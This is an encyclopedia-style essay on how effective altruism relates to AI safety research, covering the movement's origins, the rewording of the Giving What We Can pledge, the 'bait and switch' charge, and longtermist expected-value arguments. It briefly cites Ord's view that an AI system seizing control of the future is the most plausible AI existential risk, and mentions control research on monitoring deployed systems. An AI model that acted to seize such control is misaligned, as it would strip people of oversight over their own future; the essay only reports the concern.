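# Effective Altruism and AI Safety Research

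## The two communities and three ways one could depend on the other

Effective altruism is a research project and a social movement. Its members try to use evidence and careful argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good for others, and then act on the answer. The movement took shape between about 2009 and 2012, and its causes include global poverty, farm animal welfare and artificial intelligence. AI safety research is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially from capable systems that act against human intentions. The two have shared people, money and ideas for so long that outsiders often treat them as the same.

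In the autumn of 2026 that habit entered American politics. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe a run of attacks by US defence officials, including a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". They interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI risk in general before it leads to legislation. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, told the news agency AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has for years received much more money (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Robinson has an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with figures in the movement's own online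 encyclopedia, which show that 34.3 per cent of the movement's funding in 2022 went to work on the far future and on threats to human survival, a category wider than AI (EA Forum, *History of effective altruism*).

The most careful definition of effective altruism comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) divides it into an intellectual part, working out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and a practical part, using the findings to improve the world. "The good" means, as a first approximation, well-being, with everyone's counting equally. The definition doesn't require sacrifice or specify a cause. Someone who concludes that the next thousand pounds should buy malaria nets is as much an effective altruist as someone who would spend it on AI research. *Frequent questions & honest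 objections*, on the movement's website, takes the same position.

MacAskill says he designed the definition to be useful, and broad enough for people with quite different moral views to accept, so it is better evidence of what the movement permits than of what its members believe. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no mention of sacrifice in the definition. But in a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, which anyone could answer, 56.5 per cent described effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation.

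### AI safety and AI ethics

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts technical safety research into four areas. The first is risk assessment, such as measuring how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The second is developing systems that behave as specified, which includes alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The third is control, meaning ways to monitor a system in use and intervene when it goes wrong. The fourth is societal resilience, such as faster repair of software flaws that attackers could exploit with AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and India's electronics ministry.

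Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broadest definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of racial bias in face recognition would then count as fully as a study of deceptive chatbots. They acknowledge that many safety researchers and organisations tend instead to define their goal by catastrophic risks from future systems and to treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope of *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental topics of the 2025 edition, reasoning that other assessments, including a United Nations panel's, deal with the broader concerns. The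 Singapore document is less strict and includes child safety and the mental health of chatbot users.

Much of the work outside the narrower boundary is called AI ethics, a research tradition about bias, accountability, labour and power in AI systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if machines became far more intelligent than people, and they describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on its course. In their account, AI ethics draws on critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. The difference shows in how each side diagnoses a failure. If a program that screens job applications rejects too many women, a safety researcher is apt to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher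 is more likely to ask who chose the objective, whose past decisions supplied the data, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

To measure how separately the two groups work, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant ones. Only 609 of these mixed the vocabulary of both fields, and 83.1 per cent of co-author collaborations stayed within one group. This percentage has limits because they sorted papers by word choice and left out preprints, where a good deal of safety research first appears. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set, about half had used both vocabularies, so the separation is real but less complete than 83.1 per cent would indicate.

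### The groups that merged, and the name

Effective altruism grew out of several groups. One was a group of Oxford philosophers influenced by Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a person who would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give up luxuries to save distant strangers from dying of poverty. Toby Ord, one of those philosophers, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. Another group was GiveWell, founded in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld. They were working in finance when they tried to find out which charities achieved the most per dollar. Good data often did not exist, so they set up GiveWell to do the research full time.

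Two further groups met mainly online. Felicifia was a forum for utilitarians, people who judge actions by how much they add to total well-being. The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose subjects were clear reasoning and, from early on, the danger from advanced AI. The four groups overlapped. The EA Forum lists both Ord and MacAskill among Felicifia's former regulars, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Concern about AI came into the movement with the rationalists, one of its founding groups, so it did not have to be added later.

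The name "effective altruism" came from the need to name a charity. By August 2011, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a new careers advice project, wanted to register as a single charity so that they could employ staff. People also had no good word for themselves. They commonly used "super-hardcore do-gooder", and MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) reproduces an email from that October complaining that plain "do-gooder" was no better. Seventeen people voted on fifteen candidates, including Rational Altruist Community, Evidence-based Charity Association and Big Visions Network, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin. Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky is on MacAskill's list of voters. MacAskill's 2014 account dates the vote to 5 December 2011, and his 2019 chapter dates it to 3 December.

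The voters meant the name for a legal entity with no public presence, and it took a while to spread. The following March, Kaufman (2012) was still considering Smart Giving, Optimal Philanthropy, Efficient Charity and several other names in *A Name for a Movement?*, and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In February 2013, Kaufman added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

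The term was in use before the vote that MacAskill credits with coining it. In January 2003 a contributor called Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, an online group that discussed the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Anand argued that a gift to an AIDS foundation was admirable but that work on the singularity would do greater and more lasting good. Four years later Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scope insensitivity*, discussed experiments in which people's willingness to help hardly rose with the number of lives at stake. Yudkowsky advised anyone who wants "to be an effective altruist" to do the sums rather than rely on feeling alone. In a comment under MacAskill's history, Yudkowsky declined credit for inventing the term, and there is no evidence that the Oxford voters took it from the post.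 But the early uses show that people who cared about advanced AI were talking about effective altruism before the movement had that name.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2016

Most of these dates come from Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* and the EA Forum's history; the founding years of the two rationalist blogs are in the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*.

- **2000:** The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens.
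- **2003:** Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste", on the value of a vast human future.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2006:** Overcoming Bias starts, and in December Seth Baum starts Felicifia.
- **2007:** Karnofsky and Hassenfeld found GiveWell.
- **2009:** LessWrong opens, and in November Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launch Giving What We Can.
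- **February 2011:** MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launch 80,000 Hours.
- **December 2011:** Seventeen people choose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism".
- **June 2012:** GiveWell announces a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.
- **Summer 2013:** The first Effective Altruism Summit brings staff of GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to one event.
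- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and the Effective Altruism Forum goes online.
- **2015:** Singer and MacAskill each publish a popular book on effective altruism.
- **2016:** Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early technical agenda for the field.

Bostrom's writings helped to spread a vocabulary that both communities now use. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an unending worldwide tyranny. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the top priority in the most important decisions people face today. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000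 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, twice that of a programme certain to save 50. By this measure, an unlikely catastrophe can deserve a great deal of attention if it is large enough.

### Three kinds of dependence

The sentence "AI safety depends on effective altruism" can mean that the field originated in the movement (historical dependence), that it needs the movement's money and staff (institutional dependence), or that the argument for doing the research fails without the movement's moral premises (logical dependence). Each of these can be true while the others are false.

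North American seismology's history with the Jesuits illustrates the three kinds of dependence. In 1909 Jesuit colleges in the United States and Canada began to set up a network of recording stations, one of the earliest on the continent. The field therefore depends historically, in part, on a Catholic religious order, and nothing that happens later can change that. For some decades it also depended on the order institutionally, because the Jesuits housed the instruments and supplied many of the people who read them. If they had closed their colleges in 1920, a good part of the record would have stopped. This dependence faded as universities and government agencies took over most of the work. Seismology never depended logically on Catholicism, because the calculation that locates an earthquake from the arrival times of its waves contains no premise about God. By contrast, the Catholic teaching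 that prayer helps souls in purgatory depends logically on the existence of purgatory.

For AI safety, the historical claim depends on dates, on who read whom, and on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in October 2026, made a strong version of this claim, telling AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today. The timeline gives some reason to doubt it. The Singularity Institute opened nine years before Giving What We Can, so early influence must have run at least partly from AI risk to effective altruism.

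Institutional dependence comes in degrees and changes from year to year. Grant records, staff surveys and lists of contributors provide evidence of it. MacAskill credits the movement with "significant impetus and support" in making technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning in 2016. Even if this is accurate, it tells us little about 2026, when large companies and governments employ their own safety researchers. Public worry about AI has also spread beyond the movement. A 2019 estimate put the number of effective altruists at 10,000 at most, while Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

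One can test an argument for logical dependence without historical or financial records, by removing the premises that only an effective altruist would grant and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The result depends heavily on the conclusion. "Governments should require safety tests for the most powerful AI systems" needs fairly weak premises. "A charitable donor's next dollar does the most good in AI safety" needs much stronger ones, because it ranks AI against malaria, factory farming and everything else, which requires some common measure. The test also covers only one argument at a time. If a longtermist argument for AI safety fails without its longtermist premises, a different argument, about people who are alive now, may still support the same conclusion.

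## How a pledge against poverty came to admit AI risk

Cause neutrality is effective altruists' principle of working on whichever problem allows one to do the most good, with no prior loyalty to any of them. A cause-neutral donor who lost a parent to cancer wouldn't treat that loss as a reason to fund cancer research, and one who had bought malaria nets for ten years would stop if the same money could do more good elsewhere. The principle helps explain how people who joined a movement against poverty came to give money to AI safety. It is also central to a dispute about whether the movement's leaders used poverty to attract recruits for a cause they had already chosen.

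Giving What We Can provides evidence on both matters, because its staff have rewritten the members' pledge several times. At first, all members promised to fight poverty in developing countries, so they were neutral only about how to do it. They would compare malaria nets with deworming pills and pay for whichever achieved more.

### A founder with two interests

According to *Our history* by Giving What We Can, Toby Ord decided in 2009 to give a large part of his income to effective charities and found that many friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar. Giving What We Can opened that November with 23 members (Giving What We Can, 2019). Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million, an average of about $330,000 each, most of which they expected to give over the rest of their working lives. Volunteers ran the group until the summer of 2012.

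The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, a case study for a national assessment of research, describes the philosophy behind the pledge. Ord was working on consequentialism, the view that an action's results decide whether it is right. He concluded that a consequentialist should judge long-term commitments rather than single acts. It is hard to show that any one purchase was wrong, and a person who reconsiders every purchase will be miserable and probably won't give more. A single promise to give ten per cent, like the old practice of tithing, removes the need to reconsider each purchase and lets the donor spend the rest without guilt.

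From 2006 Ord was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute gave Giving What We Can administrative help and hosted events for it, as did Balliol College and the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023), a critical study of the movement, adds that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and that Bostrom helped make the new group's first logo. Ord has since written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met, in 2003.

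Ord had therefore known about existential risk for about six years when he launched the poverty pledge, and Bostrom's institute helped the group. His concern about poverty still seems to have been sincere, since in the next few years he advised Oxfam on cost-effectiveness and joined a World Health Organization working group on universal health coverage.

### Three versions of the pledge

In *GWWC Pledge History*, Kaufman (2023) recovered the successive versions of the pledge from the Internet Archive's copies of the Giving What We Can website. Kaufman's wife was once president of the organisation, but anyone can check the archived copies. The table gives each version's wording on what members' money is for.

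| When the text was in use | Members give to whichever organisations can most effectively use the money to ... | Causes that fit the wording |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2011 | "fight poverty in developing countries" | Poverty |
| From some time between February and June 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | Also health, slow-acting programmes, and preventing catastrophes that would harm people in developing countries |
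| From some time between late November 2014 and early January 2015 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" | Any cause, including animal welfare |

Donors who took the 2011 pledge literally could not fulfil it by funding AI research, but some members were still interested in the subject. That year, a pseudonymous leader of the group estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of ordinary members were strongly interested in existential risk, and said that the most committed members were "heavily interested". Gleiberman found these comments on the utilitarian forum Felicifia.

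The pledge was revised in early 2014. Kaufman points out that the new wording covered programmes that save lives without reducing poverty, and even work on existential risk, provided that the donor still thought it worthwhile when counting only the benefits to people in developing countries. Work on existential risk can meet this condition more easily than it might seem, because most of the world's people live in developing countries. They would be most of the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a donor who counted only them would still have most of the original reason to prevent it. Kaufman could find no public discussion of the revision at the time.

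The staff who proposed the famous revision at the end of the year did not think it was what let AI risk in. They told members that it would probably make no difference to anyone whose main concern was the far future, because the existing pledge already covered people not yet born. They added that some members already believed that averting future catastrophes was the best way to help humanity, including people in poor countries.

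The main newcomers were donors who wanted to help animals. An early essay, *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do?*, sorts the movement's causes by who benefits: humans alive now, animals, and conscious beings who will live in the future. By the summer of 2014 the pledge covered only present and future humans in developing countries. The last revision removed the geographical limit and replaced "people" with "others", which the staff said included animals.

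### The argument over the change

Before changing the wording, the staff sent a long document to members, then put the proposal on the movement's public forum and asked non-members whether the new version would persuade them to join. Their immediate reason for the change was that Peter Singer and MacAskill would both publish books on effective altruism in 2015. The staff expected the books to bring in many people and feared that the term would lose its meaning as people called themselves effective altruists without doing anything differently. A promise to give ten per cent would set a definite minimum for everyone.

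They also thought that a separate pledge for each cause was a poor fit for people who were supposed to follow the evidence. Someone might promise at 22 to fight poverty and decide at 30 that factory farming was worse. Under the old text, this person would have to leave one community and join another because they had done what effective altruists recommend. Kaufman similarly argues that encouraging people to commit to one cause for life is at odds with the movement's principles.

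The staff considered two other arrangements. A different organisation could have hosted a cause-neutral pledge, but it would have had to rebuild the membership records, newsletters and reputation that Giving What We Can already had. Giving What We Can could also have offered two pledges side by side. It had tried something similar with "Give More Tomorrow", which let people commit to giving once they got a pay rise or a first job, but the scheme attracted few people and confused others.

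Giving What We Can would keep its mission. It would still evaluate only poverty charities, broadly understood, and its website and events would still be about poverty. A page would direct members who preferred to help animals to another evaluator. The staff kept the words "most effectively" so that new members would not think a gift to a local charity met the pledge unless they really believed that no other charity could achieve more.

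One commenter objected strongly, arguing that nearly every morally serious person agrees that it is good to help the very poor, while animal welfare and existential risk have much weaker support in common sense. The commenter thought the poverty pledge therefore attracted people who were only half persuaded by effective altruism, and that these people helped keep the movement from becoming insular and overconfident. The commenter also feared that the organisation's mission might gradually erode until its focus on poverty was only a facade, kept up by insiders who assumed that something else mattered more.

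A staff member replied that the organisation cared deeply about extreme poverty and would continue to. Some members already thought that a climate charity or the Future of Humanity Institute was a better way to help people in developing countries, and their membership had not weakened the work on poverty. This answers the charge that the staff would lose interest, but not the concern about how the organisation appeared to outsiders, which the compromise made worse. The commenter had noticed that the website was entirely about poverty and never mentioned animals. After the change, the website would still be about poverty, but the pledge would no longer contain the word. The staff had announced this plan openly, but a student who found the website two years later would not have read the announcement.

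### What it recommends in 2026

In 2014 the great majority of donations by Giving What We Can's members went to global health and development, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*. The organisation later began to recommend work on animals and the long-term future as well. By the end of 2026, Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* listed nine options. Six were for global health, including the Against Malaria Foundation and a programme that pays families to have their children vaccinated. Two were animal welfare funds, and the last was the organisation's own Risks and Resilience Fund, which supports work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and "rogue AI". A 2026 appeal for this fund, Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, begins its list of dangers with "Unsafe AI". Giving What We Can's *Risks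 and Resilience Fund* cites a grant to METR, a group that tests advanced AI models, as its example of where the money can go.

The fund currently has no AI grantmaker for new donations. Since 2023 the staff had divided its money between two outside funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, but both are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the staff approached eight possible replacements and that only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was ready for assessment in 2026. They expect to assess others in early 2027, including the new Transformative AI Fund. Donors can already give to the Transformative AI Fund through the organisation's website, but the staff do not recommend it because they have not examined its record. They have also allowed for the possibility that no candidate will pass.

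The organisation takes cause neutrality seriously. Its staff admit AI safety as a cause but still require grantmakers in that field to show that they are among the best uses of a donor's money. Poverty still has most of the places on the list, so the commenter's worst fear has not come true there. According to Giving What We Can's *Donation platform*, 12,763 people have taken one of its pledges.

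### The charge of bait and switch

Some effective altruists have called their own movement a bait and switch, the sales tactic of advertising one thing to bring customers in and then steering them towards another. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, sets out the evidence at length in a study based on four years of observing the movement's online discussions without taking part. The study draws on 4,836 texts, including forum posts, deleted web pages, grant announcements and tax forms, from a collection of more than 12,000. Gleiberman conducted no interviews, reasoning that the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on how to talk to outsiders and that members are franker with one another.

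Gleiberman concludes that effective altruism has had two versions since the beginning. The public version, found in newspapers and popular books, is about giving to charities that help the global poor. The core version, found in the forums where leaders and committed members talk, is about AI and existential risk. Both use the same vocabulary, but its meaning can differ. Newcomers take impartiality to mean that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door, while core members take it to mean that people who will live a million years from now matter as much as people alive today. Gleiberman argues that this ambiguity is deliberate and leads recruits from the first meaning to the second by small steps. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism did describe its outreach as a funnel through which a casual audience would gradually become committed members.

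As early as 2012, in a passage that Gleiberman quotes, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tend to start with global poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Ten years later, when promoting a book on the long-term future, he said that he had taken a long time to come round to longtermism. Both statements can be true, since a person may approve of a cause for years without ranking it first. But Gleiberman reasonably objects that the later account makes the movement's interest look newer than it was.

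The 2012 remark describes what happened to newcomers but doesn't show that anyone arranged it. The 2011 Felicifia exchange is more awkward for the movement. A high-school student noted that the careers project soon to become 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about lives saved. The pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was "exactly the right thing". The leader said the project should keep emphasizing lives saved in public, let its most committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources to that cause later if an excellent opportunity came up.

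Others gave similar advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it raised visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he wrote that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. Scott Alexander, a popular rationalist blogger who supported AI safety charities, agreed that supporters should keep fairly quiet about them in public. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer, who had helped found the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, said the group prioritized the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

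Jan Kulveit, who joined effective altruism in 2016, was happy to find that the people at its centre put the far future first, because he thought their reasoning was sound. But he was uneasy that the public material presented different priorities, and wrote that, with some exaggeration, it felt like "a conspiracy or a church". Another member came for GiveWell's recommended charities, took several years to accept the case for existential risk, and "never felt duped".

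#### The cause-neutral reply

Defenders can answer that MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't specify a cause. A doctor who changes a prescription after reading a new trial hasn't deceived the patient. The phrase "do the most good" would also have acquired its double meaning without anyone planning it, because it is so broad that how people follow it depends on their other beliefs. Someone who thinks that nobody can predictably influence the far future will probably buy malaria nets, while someone who thinks that people can, and that extinction is the main danger, will probably fund work on AI or pandemics.

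The interest in AI was also public. *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, an early post for the movement's members, listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on "Friendly AI" among the main causes, alongside animal suffering. Singer's 2015 book had a chapter on existential risk and the case for safe AI, though he presented it as being at the outer edge of what philosophers were discussing.

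The reply works only as far as people were open about their current answer. A patient is entitled to the doctor's real opinion, and a doctor who thinks the second drug better but recommends the first because it alarms patients less is withholding that opinion, which is different from changing a prescription. The advice on Felicifia involved this kind of concealment. Nick Beckstead, who helped to start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, is a harder case. Gleiberman shows that Beckstead talked to journalists about ending global poverty while writing a doctoral thesis on existential risk. But the chapter's subject was poverty, and speaking for it didn't oblige him to describe his thesis. Guides for local groups later addressed part of the criticism by advising organisers to mention AI safety to newcomers even when starting with poverty, so that nobody would feel misled.

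#### What the texts prove about intent

Gleiberman's quotations show that several of the movement's founders and leading thinkers cared about existential risk from the start, and that some influential people wanted to introduce the movement through poverty because the public would accept it more easily. The quotations are not enough to establish a common plan, because Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about outreach, where strategy is bound to come up often, and did not count how many people held each view. Some of the quotations come from members who were arguing against the strategy. One pseudonymous comment shows what one leader of Giving What We Can thought in 2011, but it is little evidence of what Ord wanted in 2009. Gleiberman accepts that everyone involved sincerely believed they were doing good.

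The comparison with a shop also fails in one respect. A dishonest shopkeeper never intends to sell the advertised bargain, but people who joined Giving What We Can to fund malaria nets did fund them. By the time its pledges passed $2.5 billion, members had given $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation alone, according to the University of Oxford. The accusation that the movement lacked candour about its priorities is stronger. In 2021 Oliver Habryka, who helped to manage one of the movement's grant funds, wrote that his main reason for not wanting effective altruism to concentrate entirely on longtermism was that doing so would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. That is close to the facade the commenter had feared in 2014, although Habryka was speaking only for himself and thought the promises were binding.

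Some defenders still introduce the movement through poverty. In October 2026, after the Department of War attacked effective altruism, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post in Peter Singer's newsletter, cited $1.4 billion in donations to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. But that autumn the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told a news agency that AI safety was getting the most emphasis, so anyone who joins now has had fair notice of that priority.

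### One member's change of mind

Julia Wise's account of her conversion doesn't fit very well with either a recruitment scheme or an impartial calculation. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (Wise, 2022), she recalls reading about AI risk on LessWrong in summer 2011 and disliking the idea of spending money on it, because she was already devoted to global health and didn't want a competitor for it. The only practical step seemed to be donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she couldn't see how its work would help. The people involved all seemed to be men in the Californian technology business, which was not her culture. She could see that a badly designed AI might end everything, but there was so much suffering in the world that she wasn't sure this would be so bad.

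Six years later, a friend and co-worker who had once worked at an early version of the institute became frightened that advanced AI might arrive soon. She was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, and her alarm affected Wise in a way the blog posts had not. Wise looked at the field again and found more projects she could understand, such as work on AI policy. By then she also had children and felt strongly that they should have long lives. She began to encourage others to consider working on catastrophic risks. Her own donations changed less, because much of the obvious work on AI safety already had funding. She continued to divide her money between global health and building the effective altruism community.

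Wise heard the argument about AI at the outset and was unmoved by it for six years, which is some evidence against the idea that poverty was bait. This is only one person's story, written down years afterwards, and other members changed their minds faster or not at all. Her change of mind is also a poor example of cause neutrality. In 2024 a reader, Spencer Becker-Kahn, commented that Wise had apparently paid more attention to an emotional appeal from an old friend than to any of the arguments available at the time. Wise agreed, replying that people decide which arguments to examine for arbitrary and tribal reasons and that she wished she had had a better way of choosing.

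## The argument that the far future matters most

The core members whom Gleiberman studied took impartiality to cover people who will live a million years from now. Several philosophers, most of them close to the movement, have turned that idea into an argument for putting the far future first. It has four premises:

1. A person's well-being counts the same whenever that person lives.
2. The future could contain vastly more people than the present.
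3. People alive today can predictably improve that future, above all by making an existential catastrophe less likely.
4. When the results of an action are uncertain, its expected value is the right measure of how good it is.

If all four are true, a very small reduction in existential risk can be worth more than saving millions of lives now. *The Long-Term Future*, on the movement's website, adds that individuals and society badly neglect the problem. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the cheapest opportunities.

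### From Parfit to Bostrom

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. The number of deaths can't explain his view, because in 1984 the second war would have killed fewer than 50 million more people than the first. His reason was that survivors could rebuild. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so a war that left nobody alive would also prevent nearly all of human history.

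Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should still accept an extremely long delay in return for a little more safety, even though the size of the loss seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody can realistically hasten or delay settlement by more than some decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years.

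Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the case without space travel. He supposed that the Earth could support one billion people at a time for another billion years, and asked what a minute reduction in existential risk would be worth:

- One billion people × one billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ future lives.
- One millionth of one percentage point = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million.
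- 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

By this reckoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million does as much expected good as saving 100 million people for certain. Bostrom then allowed for minds that run on computers, which raises the possible number of future lives to 10⁵², and gave this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is then worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom printed 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion, though either number far exceeds the value of any ordinary good deed.) For anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, he proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

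This arithmetic gives the value of reducing the risk of extinction, but it is not evidence that anyone can reduce it. A donor who funds malaria prevention can at least check whether fewer children in the district are dying, whereas nobody can observe a one-in-100-million change in the chance of extinction.

### Changing the course of history

Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University was the first book-length defence of the argument. MacAskill read every chapter in draft, and Bostrom commented on a few key chapters when Beckstead was starting to write. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes Beckstead as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and former director of research at Giving What We Can.

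In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He thought it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. If humanity survived that long, he gave it at least a 1 per cent chance of settling other stars and lasting until the last ones burn out, about 100 trillion years from now. Multiplying these two chances by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion years, his low estimate of civilization's expected duration.

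Beckstead estimated the value of history by dividing it into long periods, scoring each one by how well it goes, and adding up the scores. This assumes that the value of one period doesn't depend on what happened in the others. He defended the assumption with a story in which world leaders decide that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth building for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by an earlier and very numerous people, who had wonderful lives and now live in an unreachable region of space and time. Beckstead argued that it would be odd for the leaders to conclude that the asteroid system is less important because the universe has already had plenty of good lives.

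Beckstead's conclusion is broader than Bostrom's. He used "trajectory change" to mean any lasting change in how the future unfolds, and counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case. The drafting of the US Constitution was a smaller trajectory change, because different drafters could easily have written a different document and it is hard to change now. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might be another. More recently, Forethought's *Better Futures* has developed this broader view, arguing that improving the future people get if they survive is roughly as important as ensuring that they survive.

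Beckstead's thesis led him to regard the suffering of farm animals as much less important, compared with other problems, than he had before, because he thought that relieving it would do little to alter the far future. He wrote that he did not have "great confidence" in his conclusion, but thought that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the argument to a general audience and put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. In passages quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord called an AI system seizing control of the future "the most plausible existential risk from AI", but acknowledged that experts disagree about which threat from AI is greatest.

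### A comparison with malaria nets

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the far future matters most in real spending decisions. They define strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century from now.

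Their benchmark for near-term good is the malaria net. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimated how many lives $100 would save, in expectation, if it were spent on preventing a catastrophe. For asteroids, they started from a 1 in 150 million chance that one more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century. They assumed that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and that advance warning would reduce that danger by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion.

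For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that risk by a hundredth. Each $1 billion would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000. The table gives the expected lives saved per $100 for three estimates of how many people will live in the future.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
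|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems, to prevent extinction by pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of future lives is at least 10²⁴, because even a small chance that people settle the galaxy adds an enormous number. Their lower estimate of 10¹⁴ is for readers who refuse to count space settlement or conscious computers. It assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species survives.

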